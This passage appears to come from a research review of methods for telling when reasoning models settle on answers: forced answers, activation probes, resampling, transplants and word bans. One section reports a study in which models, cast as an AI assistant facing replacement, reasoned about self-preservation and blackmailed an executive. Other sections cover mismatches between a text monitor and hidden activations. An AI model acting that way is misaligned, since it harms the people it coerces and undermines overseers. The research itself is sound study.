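Models normally finish a line of reasoning before they answer, so a trace that stops in the middle of a calculation is unusual input. Forcing an answer at that point can seriously reduce accuracy, as it did on Dalton's addition problems, but on other tasks the drop seems small. *Concise-9B* compared Qwen3.5-9B's forced answers with answers from traces of similar length that the same model had ended naturally. The naturally ended traces gave correct answers on 9 to 32 more problems out of 1,276.

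Cutting off the end of a trace has an advantage over editing it. *LIFT* (2025), which introduces a method for training models to rely on their stated reasoning, points out that an altered step may confuse the model simply because it conflicts with the steps after it. A shortened trace contains only sentences the model wrote, in their original order.

Several checks show how much the cut matters:

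- Force an answer after the complete trace and compare it with the model's actual output. In the maze study by Okcu and colleagues, the forced action matched the model's move in every decision.
- Cut at the ends of complete steps as well as after every sentence. If the answer flickers only in the middle of a calculation, the flicker probably reflects the cut.
- Replace the text before the cut with neutral filler, as *Why2Speak* did, to separate the effect of the content from that of the cut.

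Some cuts produce no usable answer. Dalton excluded replies in which the model resumed its calculation, and *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret words such as "some" and "or", dropped 1,163 of Qwen3.5-9B's traces because each had at least one cut that gave an invalid answer. These exclusions can bias the result, since a model that keeps reasoning when asked for an answer may not have decided yet. Researchers should report the number of failed cuts at each position, and calculate the commitment point both with failed cuts excluded and with them counted as undecided.

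## Reading the model's commitment from its activations

Forcing an answer interrupts the model, which can change the answer. A probe avoids this by using the model's activations to predict its upcoming answer while the model writes as usual.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, called activations. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers with 5,120 numbers each, so a trace of 1,000 tokens yields about 330 million numbers. Some combinations of these numbers may be more common before a bet of 10 than before a bet of 20, and a probe learns which ones.

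### Training a probe on unfinished traces

For *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues trained probes on two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The procedure has four steps:

1. Have the model answer several thousand multiple-choice questions, and save its activations at every layer and token.
2. Label each trace with the letter, A to D, that the model finally gave, whether or not it was right.
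3. Cut the traces at random points and train the probe to predict that letter from the activations before the cut.
4. Apply the probe to new questions at every point in the trace. It gives four probabilities, one per letter, which change as the model writes.

Boppana and colleagues trained their probes on questions from MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, and held back 528 questions for testing. They also tested the probes, without retraining, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They took their labels from the model's actual answers, so errors in forced answers can't affect their probes, as they can affect the probes of Scalena and colleagues.

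### Why one token was not enough

The simplest probe is linear and uses the activations of a single token. On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, such a probe predicted the final letter correctly only 31.85% of the time, averaged over all positions, when chance was about 28%. An attention probe, which combines the activations of all the tokens so far, reached 87.98%. In simplified form, it calculates a weighted sum:

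pooled activation = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₜhₜ

Here hᵢ stands for the activations of token i, and the weights add up to 1. The probe learns which tokens to weight heavily. In the betting trace, the end of sentence (4) might carry information about the stake while the word "JSON" in sentence (7) carries none. A single-token probe applied at "JSON" then could not detect the stake, but an attention probe could still use the information from sentence (4).

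Single tokens can be informative if the probe always reads the same position. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained linear probes on the last token before the reasoning began, using five models without reasoning training and four kinds of yes-or-no question. On three of the four tasks, the probes separated upcoming "yes" and "no" answers with scores of 0.81 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. On logical deduction, where written reasoning helped the models most, the scores were 0.69 to 0.88. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a linear probe could sometimes predict before the first reasoning token whether a model would call an external tool. The failure in *Reasoning Theater* therefore shows only that one linear rule doesn't fit every position in a long trace.

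A probe can also fail because of its training settings, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a model hasn't decided. Boppana and colleagues' attention probe scored 25.5%, no better than guessing, on the same activations when it was trained with a learning rate a hundred times lower.

### Performative reasoning as a measured gap

Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished trace: the probe, a forced answer, and a monitor that read only the text. The monitor was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which named the answer letter the trace seemed to be heading for or replied "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

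On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were far more accurate than the monitor early in the trace, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues informally define performativity as the gap between what the probe or forced answer can predict and what the monitor can. The figure they report for it, however, compares how fast the two improve:

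performativity rate = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

They smoothed the accuracy curves, took the slopes at every 5% of the trace, and averaged.

| Model and test | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

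A rate of 0.417 means roughly that the monitor gained 42 percentage points more than the probe between the start and the end of the trace, not that 41.7% of the reasoning was performative. The two methods can disagree even when the rate is near zero. If the probe rose from 40% to 70% while the monitor rose from 10% to 40%, the rate would be zero although the probe was 30 points ahead throughout.

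The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for DeepSeek-R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS, whose rate on GPQA-Diamond is still about half its rate on MMLU-Redux. Some of the gap may also come from the monitor's instruction to prefer "N/A" to guessing too early. A monitor instructed to guess earlier would probably have caught up sooner. The similar figures for forced answers are reassuring because that method needs no trained probe.

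Two of DeepSeek-R1's traces illustrate the difference. Asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe's confidence in the eventual answer was over 90% from the start. On a question about Python, the probe's confidence in option B rose to 90%. At step 38 the model wrote that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to a different option. The answer can therefore still change after the probe reaches 90%, and a researcher who treated the first such reading as the commitment point would have placed it too early in the Python trace.

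Boppana and colleagues use "performative" to describe this mismatch, without accusing the model of deception. Training rewards text that leads to correct answers, and that reward does not require the model to state an answer as soon as it settles on one.

### Larger models and early stopping

Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux test on four smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Averaged over the trace, the best probe's accuracy rose with size:

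| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion | 671 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 55.4% | 64.5% | 71.8% | 73.4% | 88.0% |

For the smallest model, the probe started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the trace. This is probably because larger models can recall more answers immediately, so the same question is easier for them. But the probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models failed at most layers, perhaps because training was unstable, so their scores may understate how early those models settled on an answer. The smaller models also differ from DeepSeek-R1 in architecture and training.

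Forced answers from the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models became less accurate in the second half of the trace, while the probes did not. Boppana and colleagues suggest that an interrupted model may give whatever answer fits its current line of reasoning.

A probe's confidence can also be used to decide when to end the reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1's probe reached 95% confidence, Boppana and colleagues stopped the trace and used the probe's letter as the answer. This saved 67.7% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 96.7% of the model's usual accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond it saved 33.4% with no loss of accuracy. For GPT-OSS, early stopping saved 61.3% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 94.9% of accuracy, and on GPQA-Diamond it saved 26.1% and kept 98.2%. Early stopping is reliable only if the probe's confidence matches how often it is right. The match was close for DeepSeek-R1, but the probe for GPT-OSS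 tended to be overconfident on GPQA-Diamond.

### Backtracking and uncertainty

Boppana and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark every step where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. They then divided DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU-Redux traces by whether the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above from start to finish, which it did in 215.

| Events per step | Probe confident throughout | All other traces |
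|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Realisation | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.045 |

That is about two such events in a 100-step trace when the probe is confident throughout, and between four and five otherwise. GPT-OSS showed the same pattern, with a rate of 0.053 when the probe is confident throughout and 0.096 otherwise. This is evidence that models backtrack more when they are uncertain, and it fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that adjusting a model's confidence could change how often it backtracks.

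The published rates don't support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that these events occur almost exclusively in traces with large shifts in belief. They imply that roughly 15% of DeepSeek-R1's events occurred in traces where the probe was confident throughout. The other group includes every trace in which the probe's confidence fell below 90%, even briefly, which is far from a large shift. The comparison also adjusts for the number of steps but not for difficulty, so harder questions could cause both the backtracking and the lower confidence.

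In a separate analysis, Boppana and colleagues tested whether backtracking happens at about the time the probe's prediction moves. They looked for changes of at least 20 percentage points in the top answer's probability from one step to the next, and checked whether a marked event followed within ten steps. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after such a shift as in stretches without one, but GPQA-Diamond showed no such relationship. For GPT-OSS, reconsideration followed 59% of shifts on MMLU-Redux, against 35% of stretches without a shift, but the pattern reversed on GPQA-Diamond. The results also changed with the window length and threshold, so there is no reliable link between the timing of shifts and reconsideration.

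The first finding gives some support for counting "wait" as dissent, since within one model, traces with many such words per step are more likely to be ones where the answer was in doubt. The second finding rules out a more common use of the count, which is to add up these words to get the number of times the model changed its mind. A particular "wait" can't be taken as the moment when the model doubted or changed its answer.

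Comparing raw rates across models is also risky, because GPT-OSS backtracked more often per step in its confident traces (0.053) than DeepSeek-R1 did in its less confident ones (0.045). Frequent debate was, if anything, a sign of real uncertainty here, which fits poorly with Videnov's label "Theatrical" for models that debate a lot.

### Five kinds of mismatch between text and activations

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tried to measure what happens at each step of a trace, which a single performativity rate can't show. They tested nine open models on seven reasoning benchmarks. Their main tool was the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to its activations partway through the network. This gives a probability for the correct answer at each step, and they counted the model as committed when that probability exceeded 0.3. They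 also checked whether the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the text so far. The two signals agreed, both yes or both no, at 61.9% of steps on average.

Li and colleagues sorted 168,302 mismatches into five types:

| Type | What defines it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated step | The signals disagree, and the answer's probability changes by less than 0.02 | 58.0% |
| Hidden reasoning | The probability jumps, but the answer stated in the text doesn't change | 19.9% |
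| Contradictory state | The signals disagree while the model is highly confident | 15.5% |
| Silent error correction | The signals disagree for several steps and then agree, with no correction in the text | 5.2% |
| Premature convergence | The model commits at least two steps before the text states the answer | 1.4% |

The paper describes confabulated steps as text that continues after the model has settled. Its definition is broader, because it also covers steps where the signals disagree because the text has mentioned the correct answer but its probability is still low. If a trace lists all four options at the start and the model decides much later, the steps in between could count as confabulated. About 85% of confabulated steps occurred in traces without premature convergence, which suggests that many may not be the early commitments the name implies. A closer check found stable commitment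 in every trace it covered, but it included only 1,704 confabulated steps, under 2% of the total.

The measure also tracks the correct answer, whichever answer the model eventually chooses. If the right answer is C and the model is certain of B from the first word, C has a low probability and never appears as a conclusion. The signals then agree perfectly, so the trace looks faithful.

Li and colleagues studied the effect of reasoning training by comparing three Qwen2.5 models with versions that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. The two models in each pair have the same architecture and size.

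| Agreement between signals | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 72.4% | 50.1% | 66.3% |
| R1-trained version | 71.9% | 55.7% | 55.7% |

The drop at 32B comes almost entirely from one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, and is about one point without it. Scores there look odd, since all nine models scored either above 89% or below 26%. The types of mismatch changed more than the overall agreement. At 32B, confabulated steps fell from 57.6% to 37.4% of mismatches after reasoning training, and contradictory states rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. At 14B, mismatches per trace fell from 24.2 to 14.7.

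Li and colleagues also tested whether the confabulated steps mattered. They cut traces at such a step and forced an answer, then did the same at a neighbouring step. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher after the cut at the confabulated step. The advantage was 8 points on a logical deduction task but disappeared on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. When they replaced a confabulated step with unrelated text, accuracy fell by 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points for other steps. This is better evidence of unnecessary text than the 58% figure, though it covers only traces where no other type of mismatch was prominent. The types overlap heavily, and premature convergence never occurred without another type.

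### What a successful probe can miss

A probe may predict the answer a model usually gives to a question without detecting a commitment in the particular run. Suppose a model answers the same betting prompt 20 times. In 12 runs it bets 10, and in the other eight it bets 20. Because the prompt is the same, the model's activations before it writes its first token are the same in every run. A probe at that point must therefore make the same prediction each time, and can be right in at most 12 runs. It detects a tendency that the later text may overturn.

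The probe may also pick up the next word. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained two probes at points just before a model named a candidate it would eventually reject. On a synthetic reasoning task, the probe for the next candidate was right 96.6% of the time, while the probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to chance. The final answer became readable only just before the model wrote it, rising from 18% of the time sixteen tokens earlier to 86% one token earlier. In the betting trace, a probe that finds "10" at the end of sentence (3) might be detecting the start of sentence (4).

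This doesn't happen everywhere. Han and colleagues used an attention probe on Qwen3-8B's answers to general-knowledge questions and found the final answer much easier to read than the next option, even before the trace had mentioned any letter. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5%, which is good evidence that it had not simply learned to solve the questions.

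A probe may decode information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. In the addition problems described earlier, Dalton could read from the activations whether a column needed a carry, the 1 that moves to the next column. Swapping that information between problems should have changed one digit in a predictable way, but one method did so in at most 12.5% of 64 cases and another never did. The swaps may have targeted the wrong place, so this doesn't prove that the model ignored the information. Cox and colleagues similarly could predict the answers of a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, to one set of questions before it began to reason, but pushing the activations towards the opposite answer hardly changed the model's answers.

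Multiple choice makes probing easier. A probe for MMLU-Redux predicts one of four letters, while a probe for the coin bet would have to predict one of up to 21 stakes. If the model bets 10 in 90% of rounds, a probe that always predicts 10 will be right 90% of the time, so a probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with that baseline.

### Control tasks and held-out questions

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell whether a probe reads information from the model or learns the task itself. They gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels mean nothing, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

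selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Boppana and colleagues trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28.24%, about 60 points below the probe trained on real labels. This test is weaker than it seems, because if each question gets its own random letter, no probe can predict the letters of new questions, however much it has memorised. The result makes a fault in the data split less likely, but it can't rule out that the probe computes the answers itself.

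A control for position is more useful in long traces. A probe that predicts whether the model has settled on an answer could score well just by detecting how far along the trace an activation is, because a model is more likely to have settled near the end. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. A probe that beats this control must be using information other than position.

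The test questions must also be new to the probe. Two prefixes of one trace are nearly identical, and 20 traces from one prompt share the same question, so a random split would put near-copies in both the training and test sets. Keeping every trace from a question on the same side of the split prevents this. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which used probes to predict how models react to altered reasoning, tried this and found that accuracy changed by less than 2 points, though the effect could be larger elsewhere. Testing on a different benchmark is even stricter. The probe for DeepSeek-R1 averaged 67.8% on GPQA-Diamond after training only on MMLU-Redux.

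Testing a probe on held-out questions doesn't remove the influence of difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used probes to predict whether an answer would be correct, and the probe appeared to contribute about three times as much when the comparison ignored question difficulty. A text-only classifier did about as well as the probe. Researchers who want evidence of commitment should include such a classifier and compare runs of the same question that end in different answers. If a probe can distinguish those runs earlier than is possible from the text, the activations contain information that isn't evident from the question or the wording.

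All these tests require open weights, which excludes the Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 models in Videnov's comparison. They can be run on Qwen 3.5 27B, the model with the lowest convergence rate. A researcher could run each game many times, train probes on the model's choices in some games, and test them on others. The games offer different options, so the probes would need labels that apply to all of them, such as whether the model raises its stake. If the probes predicted the choice before a debate began, even in games where the model's choices varied between runs, the debate would be performative in Boppana and colleagues' sense.

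## Testing whether the deliberation changes the decision

A sentence that states a conclusion may have little influence on the decision. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates. Traces containing the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in rejection 99% of the time, but including the sentence hardly changed the chance of rejection because the earlier text had already determined the decision. The sentence "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" states no conclusion, yet it raised the chance of a yes by 1.9 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the résumé.

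The commitment point doesn't show whether the reasoning influenced the answer either. If the forced answer stops changing halfway through a trace, the first half of the reasoning may have determined it, or the model may have been going to give that answer whatever it wrote. Comparing answers from before and after the reasoning leaves the same doubt. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, found that Qwen3-8B kept between 26% and 62% of its initially wrong answers after full reasoning, depending on the benchmark. In some of those traces, the reasoning may have arrived at the same mistake even though it could have led to a different answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) tracked how the expected result changed from step to step, and found that a reasoning model was locked into its wrong answer from the start in only 12.4% of responses.

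To find out whether a debate mattered, a researcher has to change it and see whether the decisions change.

| Intervention | What a difference means | What no difference can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Continue many times with and without a sentence | Writing the sentence shifted the odds | It had no effect, or the model reaches the same idea anyway |
| Remove or rewrite an objection | The objection mattered, unless the edit confused the model | It had no effect, the model restored it, or other sentences made the same point |
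| Transplant reasoning from another case | The text can steer the decision | The prompt outweighs the text |
| Ban hesitation words | The words, or the checks they introduce, mattered | The checks had no effect, or the model made them in other words |

### A hundred continuations with and without an objection

Sentence (3) of the betting trace contains the objection that losing 20 would leave little to bet with later. Suppose a researcher samples 100 continuations from the text up to and including that sentence, and 100 from the same text without it. The model bets 10 or less in 70 of the first set and 40 of the second.

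difference = 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30

standard error = √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 100) ≈ 0.067

95% interval = 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.067, or about 0.17 to 0.43

The objection therefore made the model about 30 percentage points more likely to bet small, though the true figure is probably between 17 and 43. The model often bet small without the objection, so the objection didn't change the bet in every run.

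With 55 and 50 small bets, the interval would run from about −9 to 19 points, which is compatible with no effect and with a fairly large one. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference takes about 400 continuations in each set. The interval also applies only to this objection in this trace, so a claim about objections in general needs many traces, with the uncertainty calculated across traces rather than continuations.

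### Which sentences change the answer

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison sentence by sentence. They used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect trace per problem. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 in which the model wrote another sentence in its place. From the second set, they used only those where the new sentence differed in meaning from the original. The average trace had 144 sentences, so testing every sentence takes about 14,400 continuations per trace.

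They measured the change in the spread of final answers with the KL divergence:

D = Σ p(a) ln( p(a) / q(a) )

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that reach answer a without the sentence, and q(a) is the share with it. For the bet, D = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.3), or about 0.19. D is never negative, and two samples of 100 from the same two-way split give about 0.01 by chance, so a small positive value isn't evidence of an effect.

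With resampling, sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including backtracking, had the largest effects. When Bogdan and colleagues instead forced an answer at each sentence, calculations had the largest effects. A calculation changes what the model can answer immediately, but an earlier plan may have made that calculation inevitable. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until sentence 13 started a conversion to decimal that led to 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence, but forced answers didn't, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

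Bogdan and colleagues show that backtracking can matter while the outcome is open, but their result gives little evidence of how often it matters in ordinary use. They chose problems on which the model's success varied, and left out the part of each trace after the answer had settled, where many confirmations occur. Their result therefore may not conflict with the finding by Kang and colleagues that over 90% of reflections only confirm an answer.

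### Objections that come back

After a researcher deletes an objection, the model may write it again. Suppose the model raises the same objection later in half of the 100 continuations without sentence (3). The measured difference of 30 points then comes from only the other half, and the effect of never considering the objection could be 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60, or 60 points. This correction assumes that the objection has the same effect wherever it appears.

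Other sentences can also make up for a missing one. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports negative results from removing or replacing single steps and attributes them to redundancy, meaning the model could still recover the correct answer from the rest of the trace.

Macar and colleagues measured how hard it is to remove an idea from a reasoning trace. They used a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that a company will replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. From each of four open models, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail. They resampled each sentence until its content stopped reappearing, then compared outcomes. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", stopped reappearing after about one to four resamplings, and removing them changed the outcomes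 by a KL divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003. Removing sentences about planning the blackmail had larger effects.

The measured effect of removing a plan is probably exaggerated, because Macar and colleagues kept only continuations in which nothing similar appeared later. A model that is going to send a threatening email will usually mention the plan at some point, so this filter selects runs that were less likely to end in blackmail anyway. The filter would tend to exaggerate the effect of self-preservation statements too, which makes their near-zero effect more convincing.

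If adding a handwritten objection to a trace doesn't change the decision, that is only weak evidence that objections don't matter. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences of doubt or ethical concern into traces. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences that the model produced at that point, selected for a similar meaning, had much larger effects and eliminated blackmail for some targets. The two kinds of sentence may also have differed in content, because one of the model's own was "However, that's speculative", which criticises a particular plan, while a handwritten one was "Actually, I'm not sure about this".

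### Okcu and colleagues' grid world

The maze study by Okcu and colleagues is the closest of these experiments to decisions in games. They had gpt-oss-20b move through a nine-by-nine text map, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step, the model saw the whole map but not its earlier moves, then reasoned and chose one of four directions.

In 1,276 decisions, the model was forced to answer at up to 80 points in each trace. Its preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the trace and well before the text stated it. In a smaller set of 46 decisions, 182 changes went from a poor move to a best one and 161 went the other way, so these changes improved the model's choice only slightly more often than they worsened it. The changes also seldom followed a correction in how the model read the map, since its answers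 to six questions about its surroundings switched between right and wrong at only 14 of 682 changes.

None of this shows what caused the moves, so Okcu and colleagues also transplanted reasoning between the positions in 396 pairs. When they transplanted about 90% of the trace, the move that fitted the transplanted reasoning was the top choice in 68.9% of pairs, compared with 98.5% when the prompt and reasoning matched.

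A 10% fragment had nearly as much influence as a 90% fragment. This is surprising because in the tracked decisions, the model gave its eventual move a probability of only about 0.35 during the first tenth of the trace, but with a transplanted fragment, it gave the corresponding move a probability of about 0.6 or more. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the transplants may have come from unusually clear positions.

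Adding a single sentence could also change the forced answer. Okcu and colleagues added one claiming that the model had looked again and that its second choice was correct. In 201 cases, the second choice wasn't the move the model eventually made. Among these, the forced answer always switched to the second choice when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and it switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

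These figures probably overstate how often the actual move would change, because the model had to answer immediately and couldn't check the claim. In Zhou and colleagues' test of false hints, the model nearly always recovered if it could continue reasoning. An inserted sentence that names the answer also influences the model much more than an ordinary objection does, such as sentence (3) of the betting trace.

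Editing activations had far less effect. Okcu and colleagues edited up to 12 tokens just before the forced answer, where a probe could predict fairly well how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as adding a random direction. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with ones from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases. The reasoning text can affect the answer only through activations, so the edits must have missed the activations that carry the choice. Kim and colleagues' surprise feature shows that activation edits can work elsewhere.

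### Controls for transplanted reasoning

A transplant may change a decision because of its argument, or just because it adds unfamiliar text. *The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) separated these effects in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing from left to right. It compared a coherent rationale for the opposite decision with the same kind of text in shuffled order. The models followed the coherent version about 28 percentage points more often (95% interval 24 to 31), so the content itself had an effect.

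Transplants can also reveal an influence that is spread across several sentences. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked traces that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the questions and had the model continue from longer and longer portions of those traces, 100 times for each portion. The share of wrong answers usually rose gradually as the portions got longer. Testing such a trace one sentence at a time might therefore show no significant effect, even though the trace as a whole changed the answer.

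### Banning hesitation words

A cheaper experiment stops the model from writing words that introduce objections. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, called their method NoWait. It sets the probability of 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but" and "check", close to zero at every step. These are the results for QwQ-32B on competition mathematics:

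| Benchmark | Usual accuracy | Accuracy with the ban | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 91.25% | 95.50% | −30% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.33% | 71.33% | −16% |
| AIME 2025 | 66.67% | 68.00% | −31% |

Each AIME set has 30 problems, and Wang and colleagues ran each set five times, so two points are three answers out of 150. The ban lowered accuracy more for smaller Qwen3 models that had learned to reason from another model's traces, by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025.

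Accuracy can stay stable even when decisions change, because newly right answers can offset newly wrong ones. The ban also doesn't remove all checking. In one example, Qwen3-32B still verified its solution, with fewer repetitions.

Later work confirmed that models use other wording to reflect when common reflection markers are banned. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, banned a longer list of markers in two small DeepSeek models. On school arithmetic, a model judge classified almost all of the larger model's reflective responses as still reflective under the ban. In one trace, the model continued with "There must be a mistake in my understanding" and reread the problem.

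The effects on accuracy were mixed. The larger model gained 2.3 points on a set of varied reasoning tasks and lost 1.7 on school arithmetic. Banning ordinary words of similar frequency also raised accuracy on the reasoning tasks by 1.2 points, so about half of that improvement was unrelated to hesitation. Yu and colleagues also limited responses to 4,096 tokens. Without a ban, the smaller model scored only 7.7% on a test with up to ten options per question, which is below chance and suggests that many traces never finished. A ban that shortened traces could raise accuracy simply by letting more of them reach an answer.

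How much "wait" matters also depends on a model's training. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 18 models that almost never used the word before reinforcement learning. It remained rare in 17 of them after training, while accuracy across the group rose by a median of 42.9 points. Kou and colleagues also planted arithmetic errors in partial solutions given to a version of OLMo-3 that does use the word. The model wrote "wait" within two sentences of the error in 73.7% of cases, compared with 25.4% when the solution was correct. Banning the word would therefore remove a useful response to errors from this model, but almost nothing from models that rarely use it.

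A more precise test would ban the words in only part of the trace. *Oops, Wait* (2026) found that "wait" tends to introduce a reconsideration before the answer's probability jumps, and a double-check afterwards. If banning it changed the decisions only when the ban applied before the jump, the early reconsiderations would be the ones that affected the decisions. Researchers can also add such words instead of banning them. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of existing traces, and both models it tested gave better answers. Comparing this with a neutral sentence that also prolongs the reasoning would show how much of the gain came from the instruction to check.

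### Objections that change the size or terms of a decision

An objection can lose the argument and still affect the outcome. A model might reject a bet of 10 but reduce its stake from 20 to 15. In this invented set of 100 continuations per column, a count of small bets shows no effect:

| | Objection kept | Objection removed |
|---|---|---|
| Bets of 15 | 60 | 10 |
| Bets of 20 | 40 | 90 |
| Bets of 10 or less | 0 | 0 |
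| Average stake | 17 | 19.5 |

The average stake fell by 2.5, with a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 3.1. The researcher should also compare the full distribution of stakes, because opposite changes can cancel out in the average. If an objection moved half the bets from 10 to 5 and the other half from 10 to 15, the average would stay at 10.

When a decision isn't a number, an ordered scale can still show the direction and size of a change. Macar and colleagues sorted responses to the blackmail scenario into six categories, from explicit blackmail through veiled threats to acceptance. If an objection turned an explicit threat into a veiled one, the category would change, but a yes-or-no count would treat both as blackmail. The KL divergence would detect the change but not show its direction or size, because it ignores the order of the categories. Their model judge also rated resistance from 0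 to 10, and comparing average ratings would show both.

Conditions that the model attaches to its decision are easier to miss. For example, a model may resolve to stop if it loses but still bet 20, which leaves its first bet unchanged. The researcher can add a field for conditions to the required output, but asking for them may prompt the model to invent some. To avoid this, the researcher can run several more rounds in which the model can see its earlier reasoning, and check whether the objection affects what it bets after a loss.

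## Comparing convergence across models and tasks

A model's convergence rate is harder to interpret when compared with another model's. Their traces may differ in length or in how much debate they contain, and the problems may differ in difficulty. Any of these differences can change which model looks more decisive.

### Episodes, traces and decisions

In Videnov's games, each decision has its own trace, which can contain several debate episodes or none. The two invented models below each make 1,000 decisions.

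| | Rare debater | Frequent debater |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with a debate | 80 | 400 |
| Debate episodes | 100 | 1,000 |
| Resolved episodes, each in a different trace | 20 | 100 |
| Resolved share of episodes | 20% | 10% |
| Share of debating traces with a resolution | 25% | 25% |
| Share of all decisions with a resolution | 2% | 10% |

The model that rarely debates has the higher convergence rate per episode, the models tie per debating trace, and the model that often debates has the higher rate per decision. All three rates are correct. The per-episode rate describes how a typical debate ends, while the per-decision rate describes how often a decision comes with a stated resolution.

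Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.5 122B also swap places depending on the measure. Sonnet resolves 21% of its debates and Qwen resolves 4%, but Qwen resolves more debates per 100 decisions (2.1, against 1.5 for Sonnet). If each debating round contains one debate, Qwen leaves a debate open in about 51 of every 100 decisions, compared with 6 for Sonnet.

Even basic counts can be unclear. For the run of Perplexity's model, Videnov gives 3,852 decisions, 3,872 analysed traces and 4,172 rounds with captured reasoning, but does not explain why these numbers differ. The 300 rounds missing from the analysis would matter if, for example, their traces had been cut off.

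### The margin of error on 3.5%

Of the 1,275 debate episodes Videnov reports for Perplexity's model, 3.5%, or about 45, reached a resolution. Treating every episode as an independent trial gives:

standard error = √(0.035 × 0.965 / 1,275) ≈ 0.0051

95% interval = 0.035 ± 1.96 × 0.0051, or about 2.5% to 4.5%

But the episodes come from only 70 environments, an average of 18.2 each. Episodes in one roulette game share the same rules and probably much of the same wording, so the eighteenth adds less information than the first. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports a similar effect on a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, where accounting for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

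Survey researchers adjust for such clusters with the design effect, a formula that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, applies to language models:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

Here n̄ is the average number of episodes per environment, and ρ is the correlation between episodes from the same environment. Dividing the number of episodes by the design effect gives the number of independent episodes that would be equally informative. Videnov doesn't publish ρ, so the table uses assumed values.

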